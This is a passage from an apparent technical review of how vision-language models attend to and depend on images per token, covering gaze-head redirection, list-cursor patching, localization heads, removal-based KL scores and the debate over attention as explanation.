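To test whether the description depends on these heads, the researchers forced the heads to attend to a chosen panel. They used 500 new strips, each with six clearly different scenes, and asked the model, "What is the main action or event happening in this comic strip?" Another language model then chose the panel that best matched the answer, and incoherent answers counted as misses.

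Redirecting the 100 gaze heads produced a description of the chosen panel in 83.1% of 3,000 cases, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. In one strip, the answer changed from "Cat discovers treasure map" to "Cat explores underwater" when the heads attended to the third panel. Redirecting 100 other heads from layers 20 to 35 succeeded in 14.6% of cases. Redirecting all 1,152 heads succeeded in 0.9%, because the model stopped writing coherent text.

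The contrast between gaze heads and control heads depends partly on how the researchers chose the controls. When they drew the controls from the half of the model with the lowest gaze scores, redirection succeeded in 38.6% of cases. The gaze heads succeeded more than twice as often, but they are evidently not the only heads that can influence which panel the model describes.

The size of the intervention matters here, as it did for boosting. Gandikota and Bau added a number δ to the target panel's attention scores before the softmax and subtracted δ from the other panels' scores. This multiplies the target's exponentiated scores by *e* to the power δ and divides the others by the same factor. The table shows the effect on an invented head that normally gives 0.10 of its attention to the target panel, 0.50 to the other panels and 0.40 to the text. The last column gives the success rates Gandikota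 and Bau measured for the 100 gaze heads.

| δ | Target panel | Other panels | Text | Answers about the target panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | – |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 33.2% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 79.8% |

The main experiments used δ = 10,000. The researchers added no bias to the text tokens and describe attention to text as untouched, but when the target's scores are this high, the softmax gives the text almost no attention. This probably explains why redirecting every head destroyed the output, since no head could then use the prompt or the earlier words.

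The result at δ = 1 is more informative about ordinary attention because the boost factor is only 2.7. The success rate was still twice that expected by chance, while the same change to other heads succeeded in 4.5% of cases. Modest shifts in these heads can therefore change what the model describes, though in most cases they did not. The next value tested, δ = 10, corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, so the strength needed for reliable control is unknown.

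Redirecting the same heads also worked on photographs. Gandikota and Bau directed them to a marked object and asked for the main object in "this part of the image". The model named the marked object in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% when they redirected other heads. The rate fell to 61.7% for small objects, which cover few image tokens.

### Switching panels in the middle of an answer

In those experiments, the researchers redirected the heads both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so the chosen panel could have affected the answer through the prompt positions. In a further experiment, they redirected the heads only while the model wrote. The model wrote 300 tokens, and the researchers changed the target panel every 50 tokens in a scrambled order.

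The order of the panels in the description closely followed this schedule, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. In a stricter check, where a judge saw all six segments at once and did not know the schedule, the correlation was 0.59 and 71.1% of segments described the scheduled panel. When the researchers redirected other heads instead, the description kept almost perfectly to the usual left-to-right order.

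The content followed the schedule, but the numbering continued as usual. In one run, the first target was the second panel, and the model wrote "1." before describing it. It then counted up to 9, although the strip had six panels. Gandikota and Bau conclude that separate mechanisms produce the numbering and the visual content.

A list number is a numeral, but its role here is connective, because it formats the answer and the preceding text nearly determines it. After item 2, the next number will be 3 whatever the image shows. The redirected heads were active at both list numbers and grounding tokens, but redirecting them changed the grounding tokens and not the list numbers. The redirection also took almost all of these heads' attention away from the text, so the model doesn't seem to rely on them to read the earlier list numbers either.

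This evidence comes from individual runs rather than a count of how often the numbering survived. List numbers are also so predictable that they might survive many kinds of interference. A harder test would use a connective that is difficult to predict, for example where the model could write either "while" or "because".

### How a comma helps select the next region

Connective tokens can still affect where attention goes next. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (*How VLMs Plan What's Next*, 2026) studied how Qwen3-VL-8B decides what to name next in a list. They gave the model strips of panels, each containing a letter inside a shape, and asked, for example, for the letter inside each heart. The model answered with a comma-separated list of letters.

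The researchers used activation patching on two runs with different images and questions. They copied the internal vector at one position in the first run into the second run and checked how the second run's answer changed. When they copied a comma's vector from layer 20, the second run skipped its first answer in 91.0% of cases, as if it had already given it. The two runs involved different shapes and letters, so the comma's vector must have carried information about a place in the strip.

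A further test identified what kind of information this was. In the first run, the model had written the letters from panels 2 and 4. In the second run, the hearts were in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the model had not written anything yet.

| What the comma might record | Panel that would come next in the second run |
|---|---|
| Two answers are complete | 3 |
| Panels 2 and 4 are complete | 1 |
| Everything up to panel 4 is complete | 6 |

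With vectors from layers 13 to 18, the model usually answered from panel 3. With the vector from layer 20, it answered from panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. The comma therefore seems to hold a count in the earlier layers and a position, which the researchers call a cursor, by layer 20. The model then selects the next panel at the comma, in layers 20 to 25, and the gaze heads retrieve the letter from that panel.

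At this point the comma is the newest input, but the model is generating the next letter. The result therefore shows that the model can process visual information for a content token at the position of the connective token before it. It doesn't show that the model needs the image to write a comma. This attention would be counted under the comma if sorted by input token and under the letter if sorted by output token.

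The cursor also depends on a small set of heads that, at the position of the letter just written, use the image to match that letter to the panel it came from. When the researchers altered the image information available to 16 of these heads so that the letter appeared one panel further on, the cursor moved with it in 84.2% of cases. Looking back at the image in this way would help the model keep its place in a list, which may explain the high attention to the image one step after the fruit's name in Fruit-Math. However, an answer that names only one fruit has no obvious need for this.

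Photographs gave similar results. In 83.6% of lists, the gaze heads at the comma attended more to the object the model would name next than to the one it had just named. When the researchers blocked the comma's attention to the object already described, the model named that object again in 79.6% of cases.

The study also shows that heads can control an answer without being necessary for it. Gandikota and colleagues identified 32 gaze heads by their effect on the output, including 23 of the original 100. In a task with a single answer, these heads were enough to retrieve the letter, with the model answering correctly 95.1% of the time when only they and the word naming the shape had access to the image. But when the heads' attention to the image was blocked, 88.2% of answers were still correct, because positions earlier in the prompt had also taken in the letter. When the researchers blocked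 both routes, only 2.6% of answers were correct.

### Heads that locate a named object

A related line of work asks models to draw a box around an object. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, gave models a phrase describing an object and had them write the coordinates of its box. While a model wrote its answer, the researchers measured how much attention each head gave to the image tokens inside the correct box. They added up the weights on those tokens, then averaged over the output tokens *Q* of each answer and over 200 answers:

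$$S(h) = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{answers}} \; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{t \in Q}\;\sum_{j \in \text{box}} A_t[h,j]$$

They called the top-scoring heads visual retrieval heads and tested them by setting their output to zero. The table gives the percentage of boxes that were correct, meaning that the predicted and true boxes shared at least half of their combined area.

| Model | Nothing masked | Top 5 heads | Top 10 heads | Top 20 heads | 20 random heads |
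|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 79.3 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 84.1 | 33.4 | 20.4 | 91.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 50.7 | 12.4 | 8.8 | 92.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 83.6 | 64.5 | 32.1 | 88.9 |

Park and colleagues report a loss of up to 80 points, though the loss in InternVL3-8B was slightly larger. In three of the models, masking five heads did little damage, but masking ten or twenty did a lot, which suggests that the heads can partly replace one another. Masking the 20 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B also lowered scores on other tasks, by 14 to 41 points on seven benchmarks that included counting and visual mathematics.

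The output format stayed valid, as it did with the numbered panels, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B put the boxes in the wrong place. The heads therefore matter much more for the coordinates than for the brackets and labels around them. However, setting a head's output to zero also removes any information it takes from the text, so the errors may not come entirely from missing image information.

Scoring attention during the answer identified influential heads better than scoring it at the words of the question, though the advantage varied. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking 20 heads chosen by their attention during the answer left 20.4% of boxes correct, compared with 51.1% when the heads were chosen by their attention at the question's words. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two methods did equally well.

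In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, heads selected by their scores at a single random output token were as influential as those selected by their scores at all output tokens. This suggests that the heads attend to the object while the model writes formatting as well as coordinates. The evidence is weak, however, because averaging over many answers could produce the right ranking even if some tokens carried no signal.

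Localization heads, an earlier set, come from attention before the answer begins. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, measured attention at the last token of the phrase describing the object. They kept heads that gave a large share to the image and then looked for those whose attention formed a compact cluster. Their measure, spatial entropy, marks every patch with above-average attention, groups neighbouring marked patches into clusters, and computes

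$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where *p* is each cluster's fraction of the marked patches. Twelve patches in one cluster give an entropy of 0. Clusters of six, three and three give 1.04. The researchers chose the heads that were most often among the ten with the lowest entropy.

Using attention from just three of these heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B placed a box correctly in 86.5% of cases, compared with 87.0% for Shikra-7B, a model trained for the task. This shows that the attention contains the object's location, but Kang and colleagues did not test whether the model uses it. When Park and colleagues masked localization heads in four other models, box accuracy fell less than when they masked the heads they had identified themselves.

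Gandikota and Bau compared localization heads with gaze heads by redirecting each set in Qwen3-VL-8B. They also included image heads, which a separate method selects because they pay unusually high attention to the image. The table shows how often the model described the chosen panel.

| Number of heads | Gaze heads | Image heads | Localization heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3% | 10.0% | 24.3% |
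| 50 | 63.2% | 36.2% | 41.7% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 69.0% | 60.2% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 58.2% | 58.8% |

Heads that change their attention with the question gave the best control, particularly in small sets. The three criteria selected mostly different heads. Only one of the top ten gaze heads was also a top-ten localization head, and only 13 heads were in the top 100 by all three criteria.

### Function words that introduce an object

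WISH, a method from Wahba and colleagues, chooses heads separately for each word of a caption. For every head, it estimates how far the word's score would fall if the head could no longer use the image. It keeps the heads with the largest estimated effects and maps the image patches where more attention would raise the score. WISH can therefore produce a map for "a" as well as for "horse", each based on the step at which the model writes that word.

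The main test covered 2,984 nouns in captions that named at least two objects. The researchers included only the first mention of each object, so that the caption had not already named it. The words that introduced the nouns were articles and other determiners, prepositions, conjunctions and numerals.

Blanking out the patches ranked highest for a function word that precedes a noun lowered the noun's probability more than blanking out those ranked highest for the caption's other function words. The difference in log-probability was 0.52 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.62), averaged over six models and over blanked fractions from 0 to 90% of the image, so the noun's probability was typically about 40% lower with its own function word's map than with the others. Maps made from plain attention gave a difference of 0.34, and those from DEX-AR, which weights heads by their sensitivity, gave 0.12.

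A second test compared the maps with outlines of the objects. A function word's map overlapped the next object named by 2.68 percentage points more than it overlapped the caption's other objects, a reliable but small difference (95% interval 2.10 to 3.24). The map of an object's own name overlapped the object by about 22%, but that figure doesn't subtract the overlap with other objects.

Function words that introduce an object therefore point loosely towards its region, on average. This may be because the choice of function word depends on the object, as "three" depends on the number of children. Consistent with this, blanking out the mapped patches made the function words less likely. Alternatively, the model may already be preparing the noun, as the comma experiments suggest for lists. Separate results for "the", which usually fits any object, and for numerals would help distinguish these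 explanations.

### Models with weak steering

Gandikota and Bau repeated the redirection in several other models. The table gives each model's highest success rate and the result of the same intervention on other heads.

| Model | Heads redirected | Gaze heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 66.2% | 0.0% |
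| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 150 | 38.7% | 16.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 100 | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3% | 0.0% |

Redirection exceeded chance in the LLaVA models, so their heads had some effect, though much less than in the first four models. In Bunny-3B, redirection never exceeded chance.

Gandikota and Bau suggest that steerable gaze heads form only when developers train the vision encoder together with the language model. They describe the encoders of LLaVA and Bunny as frozen, meaning that training on the combined task did not change them. A frozen encoder might produce image tokens that suit general questions but don't distinguish regions sharply enough. Their best evidence is that Bunny and Ovis use the same type of encoder, but only Ovis's developers trained it further. However, the two models also have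 different language models, and the researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis.

LLaVA-NeXT doesn't fit this explanation. The model card from LLaVA (2024) lists the "full model" as trainable in the second stage. A later post from LLaVA (2024) gives the vision encoder of a similar baseline its own learning rate, a tenth of the language model's. If LLaVA-NeXT-7B was trained this way, its encoder was not frozen, yet redirection worked no better than in LLaVA-1.5.

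Low resolution is another possible explanation. The researchers had to squeeze a wide strip into a square input, which left each panel only four columns of image tokens in LLaVA-1.5. But InternVL3.5-8B had only two or three columns per panel and still reached 62.7%, so squeezing can't be the whole explanation.

The route that image information takes may also matter. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, Zhang and colleagues found that stopping the question's words from attending to the image did far more damage than stopping the answer position from doing so. The gaze score measures only attention from the last token of the prompt, so it could miss the heads that carry image information to the question's words. In that case, redirecting the heads it does find would have little effect.

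Weak steering doesn't mean that these models lack heads that find objects. The three localization heads that placed boxes so accurately came from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Park and colleagues masked 20 visual retrieval heads in LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, and box accuracy fell from 85.8% to 5.8%. They had identified those heads in Magma-8B. LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B uses a different language model from the version that Gandikota and Bau tested.

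The exception also does not contradict the role peaks in LLaVA-OneVision, because Gandikota and Bau did not test that model. Wahba and colleagues used versions of LLaVA-OneVision, which are later models, and did not redirect attention in them. LLaVA-1.5-7B allows a closer comparison. Redirecting its highest-scoring heads had only a weak effect, but Wang and colleagues found that the image's share of attention rose at object names in its captions. A model can therefore attend more to the image when it names an object without having a small, fixed set of heads that determines which object it names.

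## Which tokens change when the image is removed

Researchers can also measure a token's visual dependence without using attention weights. They keep the earlier words of an answer fixed and compare the model's predictions of the next token with and without the image.

### Measuring the change

The usual measure is the KL divergence, which compares two whole distributions. If a token *v* has probability *p* with subscript *I* when the image is present and *p* with subscript ∅ when it is absent, the divergence at step *t* is

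$$D_t = \sum_v p_I(v)\,\log\frac{p_I(v)}{p_\varnothing(v)}$$

Suppose a model about to name a fruit gives "strawberry", "apple" and "banana" probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 with the photograph, and 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50 without it. The three terms of the divergence are 1.98, −0.10 and −0.12, which add up to 1.76 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At a step where "the" has a probability of 0.98 with the photograph and 0.97 without it, and all other words share the rest, the divergence is only about 0.002 nats.

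*Not All Tokens See Equally* uses this measure and explains why a change in entropy would be a poor substitute. A model might assign a 90% probability to "strawberry" with the photograph and a 90% probability to "banana" without it. The entropy would be the same in both cases even though the answer changed, while the KL divergence would be 2.46.

Computing the full sum over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens is expensive, so both this study and *PEAR* estimate it from the written token alone. They use the ratio *r* of the token's probability without the image to its probability with it:

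$$\hat{D}_t = r_t - 1 - \log r_t$$

In the fruit example, the estimate is 1.31 if the model writes "strawberry", 4.92 if it writes "apple" and 6.70 if it writes "banana". The average, weighted by how often the model would write each word, is 1.76, so the estimate is right on average if the model samples its words. But it can be misleading for a single token. "Banana" scores about five times as high as "strawberry", although the photograph made "banana" less likely. A high score therefore shows that the image affected the prediction, but not whether it made the word more likely.

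A signed measure distinguishes these cases. In *BTS*, Shin (2026) takes the written token's log-probability with the image and subtracts its log-probability without the image, which gives +2.20 for "strawberry" and −2.30 for "banana". *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* scores tokens from −1 to 1 and calls those below −0.25 image-negative.

### Nouns in early captioning networks

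This kind of test is older than current multimodal models. Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri (2018), in *Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators*, had four captioning networks predict their own captions again, word by word, once with the original photograph and once with the least similar photograph in the test set. They also measured how much small changes in the image features affected the next word's probability.

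In nine-word captions, sensitivity to the image peaked at the second and ninth words, which were nouns in 77% and 89% of cases. Swapping the photograph also had its largest effects where nouns were common. But the networks were less sensitive to the image at the ninth word than at the second, even though the ninth was more often a noun, so position mattered as well as role.

One of the networks kept the image features separate from its memory of the caption and combined the two only when predicting a word, so it could not lose image information as the caption grew. Its sensitivity to the image still fell for later words. Tanti and colleagues conclude that later words depend less on the image because the earlier words make them easier to predict. Sensitivity fell more steeply in a network that received the image only as its starting state, which suggests that this network was also losing image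 information.

Shin reports a similar trend in LLaVA-1.5-7B. His score is high when the image hardly changes the prediction and the text alone already favours the word. The score rose from the start to the end of the captions even when he counted only content words, so the trend isn't due only to a growing proportion of connective words.

### Geometric terms and reasoning words

Many recent measurements come from research on reinforcement learning, where the standard methods reward a whole answer and give every token in it the same credit. Several groups wanted to give more credit to the tokens that depend on the image, so they needed to score each token's dependence on it.

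*Not All Tokens See Equally* scored the tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers to mathematical problems that require the diagram. Most tokens scored low and a few scored very high. Content words had a higher average score than other tokens. GPT-5 marked the words that a reader could not infer without the image, and these "visual anchors" scored higher than the remaining words (p < 0.001). The anchors are a useful check on the score, but they are weaker evidence about role than parts of speech are, because GPT-5 chose them by judging which words needed the image.

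*Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that requires less computation. It is the cosine similarity between a token's internal vectors and those of the image tokens, averaged over all layers. Correct answers to geometry problems contained tokens with higher similarity than wrong answers did. To check that the score reflected reliance on the image, the researchers removed the image and measured how far each token's internal vectors moved. The vectors of high-similarity tokens moved much further than those of high-entropy tokens. This confirms that the image affects the model's internal state at high-similarity tokens, although a large internal change need not alter the predicted word.

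High-similarity tokens mostly named geometric objects and spatial properties, while high-entropy tokens often introduced a check, a correction or a further step of analysis. *PEAR* found the same division by removing the image. In one of its geometry examples, the angle names "OAP" and "BAP" depended strongly on the diagram. "Since", "Therefore" and "thus" depended on it only weakly, although the model was uncertain when it generated them.

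These connectives help separate the effect of a token's role from that of its predictability, which Fruit-Math could not do because its connectives were easy to predict. Here, "therefore" is hard to predict but still depends little on the image, so uncertainty about the next word is evidently not enough to make a model rely on the image. However, the evidence consists of word clouds and examples, and doesn't include the average image dependence of connectives and object names at matched entropy.

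The two studies treat uncertain connectives in opposite ways during training. *Not All Tokens See Equally* reduces the credit for all tokens with low visual dependence, while *PEAR* gives extra credit to those with high entropy. In the first study, Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 46.00, up from 43.84 with DAPO, a standard training method that treats all tokens alike. In the second, it averaged 46.25, up from 44.35 with DAPO, on a somewhat different set of benchmarks. Because the gains were similar, the training results don't settle how much the connectives matter.

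*Not All Tokens See Equally* also tested the two halves of its method separately. Accuracy on the MathVerse benchmark rose from 58.76% to 60.34% with reduced credit for low-dependence tokens, to 59.04% with increased credit for high-dependence tokens, and to 62.06% with both. This suggests that the scores reflect useful differences between tokens, but the evidence is indirect because changing the credit also affects training stability.

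### Comparing removal with attention

For invented objects, removing the image and measuring attention seem to give different results. Wang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to the image about equally when naming real and invented objects. *Not All Tokens See Equally* measured visual dependence in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's captions of 5,000 photographs and found that it was lower on average for invented objects than for real ones. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but this pattern would be expected if a model routinely attends to the image before naming any object, real or invented.

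Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, computed both kinds of score in the same seven models. Their removal score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. Their attention score is the image's share of attention in one layer. They wanted to detect wrong answers from the entropy of the answer's tokens, and used the scores to weight each token's entropy.

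The table gives the results as AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random correct one. Guessing would give 0.5. Each figure is an average over four sets of questions about images.

| Model | Entropy alone | Weighted by removal | Weighted by attention | Weighted by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.651 | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.691 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.622 | 0.611 | 0.651 | 0.653 |
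| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.616 | 0.614 | 0.632 | 0.633 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.632 | 0.652 | 0.640 | 0.663 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.650 | 0.657 | 0.660 | 0.671 |
| Idefics2-8B | 0.628 | 0.651 | 0.659 | 0.661 |
| Idefics-9B | 0.629 | 0.600 | 0.660 | 0.660 |

Weighting by attention worked better than weighting by removal in six of the seven models. Averaged over all seven, weighting by removal barely improved on entropy alone (0.634 against 0.633). Hoche and colleagues call the two scores complementary because each works better in some settings. For example, tuning selected the removal score alone for LLaVA-1.5-7B on radiology questions. But using both scores improved on the better single score by more than 0.002 only in the two LLaVA models.

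This doesn't make attention the better measure of visual dependence. The researchers used training data to choose the attention layer for each model and dataset, while the removal score had no such setting to tune. The test also measures only how well each score helps detect errors, and two scores could do that equally well while ranking tokens quite differently.

Hoche and colleagues tested whether the attended parts of the image mattered. For each token in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers to radiology questions, they masked the 10% of image tokens that received the most attention. With the full image, the average probability of an answer's tokens predicted the answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.687. The AUROC fell to 0.629 when they masked random image tokens and to 0.569 when they masked the most attended ones. In this model, attention therefore gives some indication of which parts of the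 image matter.

The removal score may have done poorly partly because the Jensen–Shannon divergence has no sign, so it treats a word that the image makes more likely the same as one that the image makes less likely. In Shin's tests on yes-or-no questions about objects, the signed change in log-probability detected LLaVA-1.5-7B's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81. Shin's other score, which combines the similarity of the two predictions with the word's probability without the image, reached 0.71 to 0.77.

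### Tracing a word to part of the image

Removing the whole image shows how much a word depends on it, but not on which part. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces EAGLE, a method for finding the relevant parts. EAGLE divides the image into regions, typically 64, and adds them one at a time. At each step it chooses the region that most increases the sum of two quantities: the word's probability when the model is given only the chosen regions, and one minus the word's probability when the model is given only the rest of the image. Ranking 64 regions takes 2,080 model runs by the researchers' formula, or about five to seven minutes per explanation.

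For object names in captions, the point that EAGLE ranked highest fell inside the object's box in 78% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. The figure for TAM, an earlier method that infers the location from the model's internal activations, was 18% to 58%. EAGLE also scored best when regions were added or deleted in order of importance, but that result is less impressive because EAGLE optimises nearly the same quantities.

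Chen and colleagues argue that comparing the full image with no image is unreliable, because a word's probability can rise and then fall as more of the image appears. In an invented example, "spoon" has a probability of 0.50 without an image. The probability becomes 0.70, 0.90 and 0.80 as the first three of four regions appear, then returns to 0.50 when the last region shows a fork covering the spoon. Comparing the full image with no image shows no change, even though each region changed the word's probability.

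EAGLE's influence score sums the amounts by which a word's probability at each step exceeds its lowest value. For "spoon", the sum is 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.90. A word whose probability stays at 0.98 scores zero. However, the score can miss a word's dependence on the image, because the lowest value comes only from steps at which at least one region is visible. If the first region raised the probability of "strawberry" from 0.05 to 0.95 and the rest changed nothing, the score would be zero even though the word depended almost entirely on the image.

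Invented objects may depend less on the image on average, but some come from the model misreading it. For example, EAGLE traced LLaVA-1.5's false report of a snowboard to a surfboard in the photograph.

DEX-AR, the sensitivity method from Bousselham and colleagues, also produces a map of the image for each word. In LLaVA-1.5, its maps overlapped the outlines of the objects by 36.3%, compared with 19.1% for plain attention. In PaliGemma, however, 20.4% of the map's total weight fell inside the object, less than the 27.0% for Grad-CAM, an older method.

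Most of the improvement in DEX-AR's signal-to-noise ratio came from weighting the words. Weighting the heads alone raised the ratio from 9.16 to 16.84, while weighting the words alone raised it to 89.29. The test used templated answers, such as "I see a dog as well as a car", and counted the object names as signal and the other words as noise. Sensitivity to the image separated these two roles clearly. But the template also makes "as well as" easy to predict, so the result has the same ambiguity as the attention peaks in Fruit-Math.

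### What takes the image's place

A missing image is an unusual input when the prompt refers to one, and each way of removing it has side effects. Deleting the image tokens shifts the positions of all the text that follows, so *Not All Tokens See Equally* masks them in place. The study of image-negative tokens adds heavy noise to the image, at step 900 on a scale where 1,000 is pure noise, but traces of the original remain. Tanti and colleagues substituted a different photograph, which gives the network a normal input but makes the result depend on the photograph chosen.

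The choice between removing the image and using a noisy one can reverse a result. Shin tried to correct LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers by exaggerating the difference between its predictions with and without a usable image. On difficult yes-or-no questions about objects, this raised accuracy from 83.58% to 84.50% when he removed the image, but lowered it to 80.71% when he used a noisy image.

The KL divergence only approximates how much information the image contributes. *Not All Tokens See Equally* describes it as the exact amount, which would be true if the prediction without an image equalled the average prediction over all images that could accompany the text. Shin points out that the prediction without an image is only a substitute for that average.

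In Fruit-Math, comparing the right photograph with the average photograph could give a considerably different result from comparing it with no image. When Gupta and colleagues blocked all access to the image at the fruit's name, Qwen2.5-VL-7B often wrote that there was no fruit or no image. Suppose that "strawberry" has a probability of 0.90 with the right photograph, 0.19 on average over all the fruit photographs, and 0.05 with no image, because "not applicable" becomes more likely. The right photograph then raises the log-probability of "strawberry" by 1.56 compared with the average and by 2.89 compared with no image. The extra 1.3 comes from the model's shift toward "not applicable" when the image is missing, rather than from anything the photograph shows about the fruit.

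### Words that repeat what the image showed

Because the earlier words stay fixed, a removal score credits each piece of visual information to the first token that reveals it. For an answer *y* to question *q*, the signed scores of the tokens add up to the score of the whole answer:

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid I, q)}{p(y \mid q)} = \sum_t \log\frac{p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}$$

If the image raises the probability of "an" from 0.20 to 0.95, and that of "apple" after "an" from 0.60 to 0.98, the scores are 1.56 for "an" and 0.49 for "apple", so the article seems to depend on the image more than the noun does. Later mentions of "apple" may score close to zero, so an average over object names will be lower in answers that repeat an object's name, even if the model names objects in the same way throughout.

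*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* shows that the content of the earlier text, not just its length, affects whether the model still needs the image. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B which quarter of an image contained a particular object, and then how many objects of a given colour were in that quarter. They wrote the first reply themselves. If it named only the quarter, blocking access to the image during the second answer reduced accuracy. If it also listed the colours and shapes of the objects there, blocking had almost no effect. Accuracy still fell when a reply of the same length listed shapes but not colours.

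Even when the answer began with identical words, the effect of later blocking depended on whether the question's tokens had been able to attend to the image. Full removal keeps the text of the earlier words fixed, but the model processes the question and those words again without the image, which also removes the visual information stored at the question's tokens.

A low removal score therefore shows that the text is enough to predict a word, but not that the model took the word from the text. When the photograph is present, the model may still use it to write "strawberry" a second time, and either source would lead to the same word. One way to tell them apart would be to change the first mention to "apple", keep the photograph, and see which fruit the model names next.

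## Whether attention weight measures influence

Much of the evidence so far depends on the assumption that a model draws more on the parts of its input that it attends to more. That assumption can fail inside the attention head, which multiplies each weight by a value vector that may be large or close to zero. It can also fail afterwards, because later layers may make little use of what the head adds.

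### Weight, size and effect

Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, an image token with a weight of 0.9 and a puzzle token with a weight of 0.1. Their value vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 20), so the image token adds (0.9, 0) to the output and the puzzle token adds (0, 2). The puzzle token contributes more than twice as much even though its weight is a ninth as large. These numbers adapt an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021).

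A large contribution can still have no effect. If the choice between "strawberry" and "banana" in the later layers depends only on the first of the two numbers, the puzzle token's contribution doesn't affect it.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an earlier text model that fills in missing words. They measured each position's contribution by multiplying its attention weight by the length of the vector the weight applied to. Punctuation and the markers that separate passages received high weights but contributed little, because the separators with the most weight tended to have the shortest vectors (the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Across all positions, vector lengths typically stayed within about 22% of a head's average. Weight is therefore a reasonable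 guide to contribution for most words but a poor one for attention sinks such as the separators.

Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although they received about as much attention. Many of the earlier words in an answer are common ones such as "the" and "is", so if multimodal decoders behave the same way, the growing share of attention on those earlier words overstates how much they contribute.

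In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word to its German source more accurately using vector lengths than using attention weights alone. In one example, the model had written "a" and was about to write "student". Its earlier layers attended to "ein", the source of "a", and its later layers to "Schüler", the source of "student". Attention can therefore reflect both the word just written and the word to come, which makes the peak after the fruit's name in Fruit-Math harder to interpret.

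The objection about value vectors affects some comparisons more than others. In each head, a decoder computes an image token's value vector once, when it processes the image, and reuses it at every later step. If a head's weight on one patch doubles between the lead-in and the fruit's name, that patch's contribution to the head's output also doubles. Comparing attention to the same patch across two token roles is therefore safer than comparing attention to the image with attention to the puzzle, because the image and puzzle value vectors may differ in length. But an attention share adds up many patches and heads, so it can rise because attention moved to patches that contribute almost nothing.

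### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers debated whether attention weight measures influence before multimodal decoders were common. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights in text models often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that very different attention patterns could produce equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that the alternative patterns did poorly on a simple diagnostic test. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that researchers who want to know which inputs mattered for a prediction should use methods designed to measure that.

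Dangal and Shakya (2026) examined the question in text-only models that write one token at a time, in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They added a bias to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation, which raised attention to those positions by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, gains over short distances cancelled out losses over longer ones, and LLaMA-3.2-3B seemed to get worse. They conclude that these tokens matter because of the information their internal vectors hold, rather than how much attention they receive.

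The evidence for this is limited. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only for positions five tokens back, and each LLaMA result comes from two runs. They also report that a model's loss of attention over distance does not predict how well it retrieves facts, but one of their main comparisons suggests that it does. At a distance of 80 tokens, LLaMA-3.2-1B had lost more of its attention than OPT-1.3B (89.7% against 81.7%) and ranked the right name first less often (58.5% of trials against 84.0%). Their experiment also increased attention *to* connective tokens in the context, which is different from changing what the model attends to when it writes one.

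### Removing many heads at once

One way to measure a head's influence is to cut it off from the image and see how much the prediction changes. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, tried this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, asking it to name the main object in a photograph in one word. In 80% of cases, cutting off any single head produced no more than 5% of the change produced by cutting off all of them.

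Heads can be important despite such small effects. Suppose two heads both carry the information that the photograph shows a dog, and either one is enough for the model to write "dog". Removing one head at a time would give both a score of zero, because the other head still supplies the answer, but removing both would make the model fail. Later layers can also hide a head's effect by compensating for its removal.

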